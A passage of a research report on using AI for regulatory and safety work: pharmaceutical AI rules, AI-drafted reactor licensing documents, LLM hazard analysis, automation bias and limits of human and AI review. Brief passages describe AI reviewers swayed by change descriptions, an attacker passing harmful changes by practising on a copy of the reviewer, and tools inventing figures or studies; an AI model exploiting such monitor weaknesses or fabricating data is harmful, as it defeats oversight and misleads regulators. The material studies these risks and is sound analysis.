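The draft requires the models it allows to pass a demanding test. Experts on the manufacturing process must set the passing score in advance, at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces. The model's developers must never have had access to the test data, which must cover every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect, with enough cases for adequate statistical confidence.

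Showing that an AI inspects vials as well as people do can require a lot of data. Suppose human inspectors miss 1 in 100 cracked vials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI does no worse, a drug company could test it on 299 cracked vials, and the AI would have to catch them all. For five types of defect with the same miss rate, the company would need 1,495 defective vials. It also has to know how often its inspectors miss defects, which it may never have measured.

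The ban on generative models is strict. Requiring identical outputs makes a test easier to interpret, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Statistical tests can also measure the error rate of a model whose answers vary. Regulators are reconsidering the ban. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* reports that responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts about safeguards. It asked them, among other things, whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of safeguards and human oversight.

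In February, the EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected date. The text was still a draft in early November.

In April 2026 the FDA applied its existing rules in a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The article notes that it is unclear how thorough this review must be, and whether a well-tested tool would need less.

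Reviewers who check each output separately can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved manufacturing process. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. But comparing several months of results across sites showed that the AI had never rated a deviation at one packaging site as high-risk. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". When those words were missing, it rated deviations low or medium, including some that should have been high.

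## Can AI write the safety analysis and the licence application?

A reactor developer has to make most of its case for approval on paper, before the reactor exists, whereas a drug company can first test its product on volunteers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews that case and must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. AI can now write hundreds of pages of such an application in a day, but how much that helps depends on how much of the work is writing rather than engineering.

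### What a reactor application has to demonstrate

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) summarises the NRC's approach as a set of questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and what performance the plant needs. The applicant answers them partly by analysing design-basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. A broken coolant pipe is a typical example. The plant also needs several barriers between the radioactive material and the public, so that a single failure can't defeat them all.

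Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a chain of failures would get past those barriers. For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the plant loses its cooling once in 200,000 years.

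Now suppose that one time in 1,000, something such as a flood or contaminated fuel stops both generators at once. The plant then loses its cooling about once in 18,000 years, 11 times as often as before.

A level 1 assessment estimates only how often the reactor core would be damaged. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the containment building, and level 3 estimates the resulting illness and deaths. If loss of cooling always damaged the core and the containment then failed one time in ten, a release would occur about once in 180,000 years.

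The arithmetic in a probabilistic risk assessment is easy, but someone has to identify what could cause an accident, such as a flood. Even the 1975 study that introduced the method to reactor regulation overlooked several causes, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, as Guerra and Khlaaf note. An AI that copies an assessment into a new format can get every figure right and still omit a hazard that the original engineers missed.

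### One chapter in one day

An executive order of May 2025 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that licensing took NuScale, a developer of small reactors, about seven years and $500 million. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC's review took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages.

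Some developers have to describe the same reactor twice, first to get the US Department of Energy's approval to build a demonstration reactor and then to get an NRC licence for commercial use. The department's standard for the first approval, *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), is meant to make that work reusable in the NRC application, but the NRC expects its own format and content.

On 26 March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that AI had done part of this conversion. Gordian, a tool made by the company Everstar, produced a 208-page document in one day for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) uses for studies. The department says a team typically needs four to six weeks.

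Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives more detail, mostly from a department spokesperson. The document was chapter 5 of an application, and the work went roughly like this:

1. Experts had already written the source documents: a safety analysis for the INL site, a preliminary one for the reactor, and one for a facility that tests small reactors.
2. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which told the AI what each section needed, how the two sets of rules correspond, and to state only what it could cite.
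3. Gordian searched the sources, along with NRC records and federal regulations, for relevant passages. A language model then wrote the text from them, with citations.
4. Gordian flagged information that was missing or inconsistent.
5. An expert checked the result for accuracy, gaps, consistency, grammar and structure.

The expert considered it about as good as a "Revision 0", the first issue of a document that its writers expect to revise. Neither the department's announcement nor its answers to Nuclear News gave the number of errors the expert found or how long the check took. The department praised Gordian for identifying missing information but did not list the gaps. The spokesperson said the output could be only so complete because preliminary safety analyses are incomplete by nature.

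The one weakness the spokesperson named was that Gordian sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. If the application gives 900°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the reactor up to its safety limit without breaking any written rule. Checking that each number has a citation would not catch the mistake, because 900°C does appear in the source documents, as the safety limit.

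Experts had already identified the hazards and analysed the accidents, and the test was only to convert their work. The department says Gordian has physics and engineering tools, but the test did not show whether it could have found an accident that the experts had missed. No second team converted the same chapter by hand, so the four to six weeks is a general estimate. The single day excludes the time spent writing the source documents, and probably also the time spent on the skill modules and the expert's check.

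The NRC has not accepted the document as part of an application. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the partners in the test, but the Energy Department's announcement does not. Neither describes an NRC review. The department's next steps include an AI agent that compares documents with NRC guidance, a scoring scheme for Gordian's output, and a pilot with approved safety analyses from volunteers.

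### INL's own evaluation

INL has published a much more detailed evaluation of a different tool, made by Microsoft, on the same hypothetical reactor. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had the tool write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis from INL's design documents. The tool used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because the government's secure computing service offered nothing newer at the time.

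The containment building in the design may leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres of gas per second at a set test pressure. The AI tool wrote 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the sources. Someone using that figure as the limit could pass a building that was too leaky, such as one that leaked 9,000.

The draft also included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are used in other kinds of reactor. It gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It also contained comments that the tool's AI agents had written to each other while drafting.

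The tool's matching threshold helps to explain the inventions. It sets how closely a source passage must match the topic before the tool gives it to the model. At 20 per cent, the text included features such as a secondary control centre, which many nuclear plants have but which did not clearly come from this project's documents. At 100 per cent, the text stayed closer to the sources but left out details such as the wind and snow loads. A reviewer with only general knowledge of nuclear plants could easily accept the secondary control centre, so somebody who knows this particular plant needs to check the text.

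Newer models did better on the one section that INL used for the comparison. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct leak limit, although GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. INL's average scores were 2.5 out of 5 for Microsoft's tool, 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude. This suggests that the old model caused many of the errors, but one section is too little to estimate how often a newer model would make such errors.

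INL's safety analysts estimated that even the flawed draft would save about half the time needed to write the document. Nobody timed a team finishing the draft or writing one from scratch. The evaluation also fell short of its plan to compare the draft with an approved safety analysis and have department staff conduct a mock review. The approved analysis used an older format, and the case study included no mock review.

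When the department announced the Everstar test, it also cited "a recent study" for the claim that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review by as much as 50 per cent. The wording closely matches the summary of that original plan, which proposed a way to evaluate a tool and contained no measurements.

### Does writing the documents make the plant safer?

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to the whole approach. They argue that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that preparing the documents is how they learn to do this. British nuclear rules explicitly require operators to demonstrate this understanding. If an AI prepares the documents, the operator could have a complete application without learning what is in it.

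They also argue that very small mistakes in licensing can have catastrophic consequences, and that convincing text hides such mistakes. They think a review careful enough to find them would probably take longer than writing the documents without AI.

The argument about understanding seems strongest for hazard analysis. An engineer who has asked how both generators could fail at once will probably notice the problem if somebody proposes storing the fuel for both in one tank. Engineers learn much less from copying a finished analysis into the NRC's format, although people who move text between formats also find contradictions. The department's spokesperson similarly claims that Gordian can reveal problems that several rounds of human review might miss.

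Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. That result is less relevant to a tool that works from source documents, and both models are now old. But Microsoft's tool wrote the wrong leak limit even though its sources contained the right one. Guerra and Khlaaf also claim that reviewing takes longer than writing, based partly on an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 made programmers 19 per cent slower. That experiment did not involve licensing work or current models.

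Security is a further concern. Licensing documents can contain sensitive details of a plant or its fuel, and an attacker who tampered with a model could make it write a persuasive case for an unsafe design. The Everstar test avoided exposing sensitive details by using only public documents. The planned pilot will need a secure computing environment.

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, gives the opposite view in an interview with Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site. Harter says that AI drafts regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time, which leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures. He says AI gets "between 70 and 90%" of the way, and that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it.

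Harter speaks from daily use of these tools, but the interview contains no data on where the saved hours went. A company could just as well use those hours to submit earlier or employ fewer analysts, and the 18-month limit on the NRC adds to the pressure for speed. INL also has a stake in faster licensing. According to E&E News' *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump*, INL's director and two colleagues proposed that the Department of Energy, advised by INL, replace the NRC as the main safety regulator for advanced reactors.

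Neither side has the evidence to settle this question. In a useful experiment, researchers would have two similar teams work on the same reactor, give AI to only one team, and plant some errors in the source documents. They would record the hours each team spent and the errors it caught, then ask each team how the plant would respond to a failure that the documents don't describe. That last question would directly test Guerra and Khlaaf's main claim.

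### Can AI find the hazards?

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards:

- **Failure modes and effects analysis** takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would happen next.
- **Fault trees** start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
- **HAZOP** (hazard and operability study) takes a team through a plant section by section, combining words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. "Reverse flow" might lead the team to ask what happens if a pump stops and a valve sticks open.
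- **STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks at commands instead of parts. For an emergency shutdown, it asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, if it comes when it shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

All four depend on working through lists of prompts, which language models can do however long the list is. The difficulty is that their answers may not apply to the system in question.

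Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe free software in which language models carry out some of the tasks in an STPA, in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy. But a model can do such tasks accurately even when the list of hazards it works from is incomplete.

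In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out a whole STPA alone. They also had each model analyse how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, but both models' analyses had weaknesses.

An earlier study was more optimistic about people and AI working together. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts with careful design. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is weak evidence about their current limits. But it did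 show that the way people and the model divide the work affects the result.

Missed hazards are the most dangerous error and the hardest to count. Researchers can compare an AI's list of hazards with one from experts, but the experts may have missed some too. If the AI finds a real hazard that the experts missed, researchers who simply compare the two lists may even count it as made up.

The AI tool can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that perform STPA, treating the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as parts of one system. It found that the tool could send out a report while its checks still showed errors, that somebody could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, and that results could come from different versions of a model without anyone noticing. Blocking reports that still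 have errors and recording the model version would deal with the first and third hazards with little effort.

### Can AI write or review the safety case?

After the hazard analysis, somebody has to write a safety case, which is the argument that the design deals with the hazards. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). AI would save people a great deal of reading and writing if it could produce safety cases reliably.

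In March 2025, Graydon and Lehman reviewed the research on using language models to write safety arguments for NASA. They found no substantiated evidence that the models can write these arguments, or parts of them, appropriately, according to Guerra and Khlaaf. They also found no studies that compared the costs of different ways to write or assess the arguments, or that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it.

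Graydon and Lehman were particularly doubtful that a model could find reasons why an argument might be wrong. A model trained on many safety cases can produce objections that resemble earlier ones, but a new design may fail in a new way. They also rejected the idea that further training on suitable examples would solve this.

*LLMs as Judges* had four language models review existing safety cases and similar arguments using explicit rules. It scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and concluded that a person must remain involved. A coherent review can still miss the one false assumption in 500 pages. A better test would plant known flaws in a set of safety cases and count how many the models find and how many false alarms they raise. Tan tested the wing spar checker this way, using altered designs.

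### When the regulator also uses AI

The NRC's staff also use AI. At a symposium in March 2026, its chief enterprise architect, Nicholas Buggs, said that experts always check the AI's output, according to FedScoop. How well such checks work depends on how much time the experts have and whether they can see the sources.

Dave, of Argonne National Laboratory, wants AI to handle much of the correspondence between regulator and applicant. A study of more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors found that 95 per cent of the exchanges raised no issue that would block approval. AI agents acting for each side could settle these quickly, and the rest would still go through a formal route. Dave estimates that an application could then take 15 months and cost $28 million.

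These figures are projections, and they depend on knowing in advance which questions are harmless. A request to confirm the containment's leak limit might look like a formality. If the applicant's agent answered 10,500 and the regulator's agent found the same figure in the application, the agents could close the question without either engineer learning that the figure in the design was 5,500.

In June 2025, the FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa to help staff with tasks such as summarising documents. The following month, CNN reported that current and former employees said Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could invent things, and the agency said that staff did not have to use it. The employees' accounts don't show how often the errors happened or whether any affected a decision, but a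 reviewer who has to look up every study Elsa cites may save little time.

Errors of this kind are easier to catch when the applicant's experts and the regulator's experts work separately. If both sides use similar AI models, they may overlook the same errors, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

A method for estimating wildlife populations can also estimate how many hazards a safety analysis has missed. Suppose an applicant lists 40 hazards and the regulator independently lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The regulator found half of the applicant's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are still missing.

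Now suppose both sides started from lists that the same model wrote, and 28 of the regulator's 30 hazards are also among the applicant's 40. The regulator seems to have found 70 per cent of all the hazards (28 of 40), which puts the total at about 43. The two lists together contain 42, so only about one hazard seems to be missing. If there are really 60 hazards, 18 are missing from both lists.

Checking an application with a model from a different company may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes. A regulator could instead have its own engineers list the hazards before they see the application or any AI output. It could also ask applicants which model they used and for which parts of the analysis, so that its engineers know where agreement with their own AI tools is weak evidence that the analysis is right.

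## How reliably do people catch errors in AI-produced work?

When no program can check an AI's work, a person usually has to. For example, an expert reads the converted chapter of a reactor application, and a drug company's quality unit approves the AI's production records. Their authority to reject the AI's work only helps if they notice the errors in it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting an AI's wrong figure for a containment leak limit, and an error of omission by overlooking flooding because the AI left it off a list of hazards.

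Psychologists knew about automation bias long before language models. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a problem of attention. Tan adds that they found training alone did not prevent it. Explanations don't reliably help either. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's explanations accepted more of its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

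Reviewers' attention could drift when errors are rare. If one in 100 of an AI's outputs contains a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99 times out of 100 and may never hear about the error they missed. That reviewer has good reason to trust the AI more each month, but gets very little practice at finding its mistakes.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

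| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with a correct suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

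A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the errors lowered these physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20).

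That is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to significantly below baseline.

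AI advice can still help on average, because most of it is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from the AI system CORA and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

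The sources strongly influenced whether physicians followed the AI. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and causation could partly run the other way, since someone inclined to believe an answer may also judge its sources more favorably. Still, the result is a reason for caution about AI-drafted safety documents, where a citation after every figure is meant to reassure the reviewer.

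The study's counts also imply that CORA's own answers were right in about 87.5 per cent of cases, so the physicians did worse with CORA than CORA did alone. They rejected some of its mistakes but more of its correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors working with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Diagnosing written cases is an unusually favourable task for a language model, but adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically make a result more accurate.

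Not every experiment has found such strong effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to follow the AI across an important threshold only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong. The wrong changes made up about 7 per cent of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate isn't comparable with the radiologists'. Time pressure didn't make wrong changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

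Most of this evidence comes from clinicians answering one question at a time. An engineer reviewing a stress report may have several days and a colleague to ask, but the report may be hundreds of pages long, and nobody has told the engineer which question to answer.

### When there is more to review

If an AI produces 1,000 items and 10 contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors misses one. The same reviewer misses five if rushing lowers the catch rate to 50 per cent.

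Suppose an AI produces 1,000 items containing 10 errors, and a reviewer misses one. If output doubles at the same error rate, there are 2,000 items with 20 errors. If the reviewer now has to hurry and misses ten, doubling the output has led to ten times as many missed errors.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured by the number of changes to the company's code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so it is harder to tell how much of the increase AI caused. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output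 about 1.5 times.

The company also had more active developers, so the total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The fall in human review looks worse in absolute numbers. In early 2025, 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 made in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

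The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. Reviewers commented on about 21 per cent of changes, down from 39 per cent. They still approved around half of all changes without comment, but a typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before. A reviewer may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but the approval alone doesn't show this.

None of this had an obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, though it would have risen if developers had had to withdraw a lot of faulty code. The reviews that the company gave up may not have been catching much, AI reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the errors may not have come to light yet. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. A company that sells customer-support software usually hears about faults quickly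 and can fix them the same day. A similar record would be much less reassuring for a flight computer, where a fault may have no effect until a rare sensor failure years later.

Review of AI-written code is also patchy in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappears when the analysis weights changes by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made jointly by people and AI were closed without any explicit review.

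### A checking tool at a car supplier

Teams that build safety-critical products can't skip reviews so easily. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a company that makes software for cars, with separate tools for writing code, editing it and checking it against a set of rules. In most coding assistants, the model determines when to run a check. This one also lets developers run the check whenever they like, because a model is a poor judge of whether code it wrote needs scrutiny.

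Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. When asked which tool they used most, they chose the checking tool four times and the other two tools three times each. These are survey answers rather than records of use. Developers also ran the check on code they had written by hand, so they seem to have valued it for more than catching AI errors.

The check is fairly weak because it looks for patterns in the text of the code, such as a test that a memory address is valid before the program uses it. By this measure, C code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped broke 2.45 coding rules per function, while the best AI version broke 1.22. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't think the AI's code was better. Engineers often leave out a test when another part of the program already guarantees the condition, and the checker can't detect that guarantee. The AI adds tests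 everywhere, which improves its score but takes up memory and makes the program's timing harder to analyse.

The developers were sceptical despite the good scores. Only one of the nine said the assistant's code always followed the rules, while five said it did most of the time.

### Can a second AI review the first?

AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to review 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. They did not tell the models that there was a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.7 per cent for a model from five months earlier.

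The original reviewers missed half of these bugs, which were discovered only after the change was in use. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of them. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch errors that people miss.

The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program. On one company's private code, their scores were up to 25.5 points lower, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Safety-critical code is likely to have more of these bugs too. The score doesn't count false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time.

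A much smaller experiment also suggests that AI reviewers struggle when they lack background knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on five short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. When finding the bug required specialist knowledge and the models had no specification, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the function and the model.

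When an AI wrote the code, a second AI may make the same mistakes, even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected by chance.

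An AI judge is too lenient towards a model that makes similar mistakes to its own, because it approves wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that all nine favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

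Both studies used older models and exam-style questions, so their figures don't carry over to code or safety documents.

An AI that revises its work until a second AI accepts it could also find a description that persuades the reviewer to accept flawed work, even without intending to deceive anyone. Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026), cited by Zinovyeva and colleagues, found that the description of a change can sway an AI reviewer. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the reviewer got a harmful change through in every case they tried.

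How much a second AI helps also depends on whether it adds to human review or replaces it. Suppose there are ten serious errors, and a hurried person catches half of them while an AI reviewer catches 70 per cent. If they miss errors independently, about 1.5 get past both. If the person catches only errors that the AI also catches, three get past both, the same number as if the company dropped human review. A careful person who catches 90 per cent would miss only one.

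There is less evidence on whether AI critics help people find more faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewing code using AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI drew their attention to the places it commented on.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average of accuracy ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic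 light from that of the test score. If the light was responsible, it may have helped by showing physicians when to be suspicious while leaving them to work out what was wrong.

### Designing a better review

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this made people less likely to over-rely on AI. But it doesn't fully solve the problem. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

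A separate first answer also shows where the person and the AI disagree. In 219 of the 736 decisions in that study, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. If a third person had settled all of those cases correctly, accuracy would have been at least 94 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent when the physicians decided for themselves whether to switch. A real third person would get some cases wrong, but there is a lot of room for improvement.

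However, the reviewer has to do the whole task, which uses up much of the time AI saves. This approach therefore makes most sense for short tasks where a mistake would be serious, such as listing a plant's hazards.

For longer work, it helps to make the AI's answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The certificate for the power plan is an extreme case, because it lets the operator confirm the lowest cost with one line of algebra. An AI that drafts a reactor application could put the source's exact words beside every temperature, so that the reviewer could quickly see whether 900°C was a safety limit or part of the normal operating range.

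An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they review. If a reviewer catches all of 29 planted errors, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the reviewer catches at least 90 per cent of similar errors. The result may not hold for other kinds of error, since detection in the tests on planted bugs ranged from none to all depending on the kind of bug. The organisation has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards. The physician trials used planted errors to measure how people respond to bad advice, but they did not test whether routinely planting errors makes reviewers more alert. It might, because reviewers would then come across errors more often.

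When there is too much to review carefully, reviewers can spend more time on the riskiest items. Yang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into complex changes, and He and colleagues want companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without a human review. Suppose a reviewer can either skim 1,000 items and catch half of the ten errors in them, or read 500 carefully and catch 90 per cent of the errors in those. Skimming catches five errors. Reading 500 items chosen at random catches about 4.5, because they will contain about five errors. If the reviewer reads the riskier half instead, and it contains eight of the ten errors, careful reading catches about seven.

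This calculation assumes that somebody can tell which items are risky. If an AI does the ranking, it may have a blind spot, like the model that never rated any deviation at one packaging site as high-risk. The reviewer should therefore also read a small random sample of the items ranked as low-risk, as carefully as the others, to check for serious errors that the ranking missed.

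## How much speed does assurance cost, and when is it worth paying?

Suppose a company needs ten years to develop a new reactor, three for design and seven for verification, counting tests, reviews and approval. If AI makes design ten times faster, the project still takes 7.3 years. If AI also halves verification, it takes 3.8. In general, when design becomes *a* times faster and verification *b* times faster,

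project time = 3/*a* + 7/*b*

Halving verification saves 3.5 years, which is more than the company would save if design took no time at all.

The seL4 kernel is a more extreme case. Its proof took about ten times as much work as the kernel itself, so writing the kernel ten times faster would have cut the total only from about 22 person-years to 20.2.

In real projects, some verification consists of waiting, such as the 52 weeks that each patient takes the drug in rentosertib's phase 3 trial. If two of the reactor's seven years are spent waiting and AI halves only the other five, the project takes 4.8 years. But part of the seven years may be spent redesigning things that failed a test, and faster design would shorten that part too.

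### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of a speed-up in writing software reaches the finished product. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

Using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent in total. Releases rose by only 30 per cent, but that figure leaves out the agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is the fair figure to compare with the rise in releases.

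The gain shrank at every stage between writing code and publishing it:

| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *G* and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

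(0.75/*G*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Demirer and colleagues estimated the numbers in this formula from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If the amount of code were unlimited, the first term would vanish and the number of files would grow by a factor of 1.59. Applying the formula four more times, once for each later stage, leaves releases only about 9 per cent higher. In practice releases rose more, because agents also help with later stages. The model is highly simplified, as they acknowledge, but it leads to the same conclusion as the reactor example.

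Verification explains at most part of the gap. The human effort in the model includes coordination and design decisions as well as review. Much of the gain in lines of code doesn't carry over to commits, even before a colleague reviews anything, and AI's wordier code may inflate the number of lines. A team that publishes a version every month may also put more changes into each version instead of publishing more often. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI does them badly.

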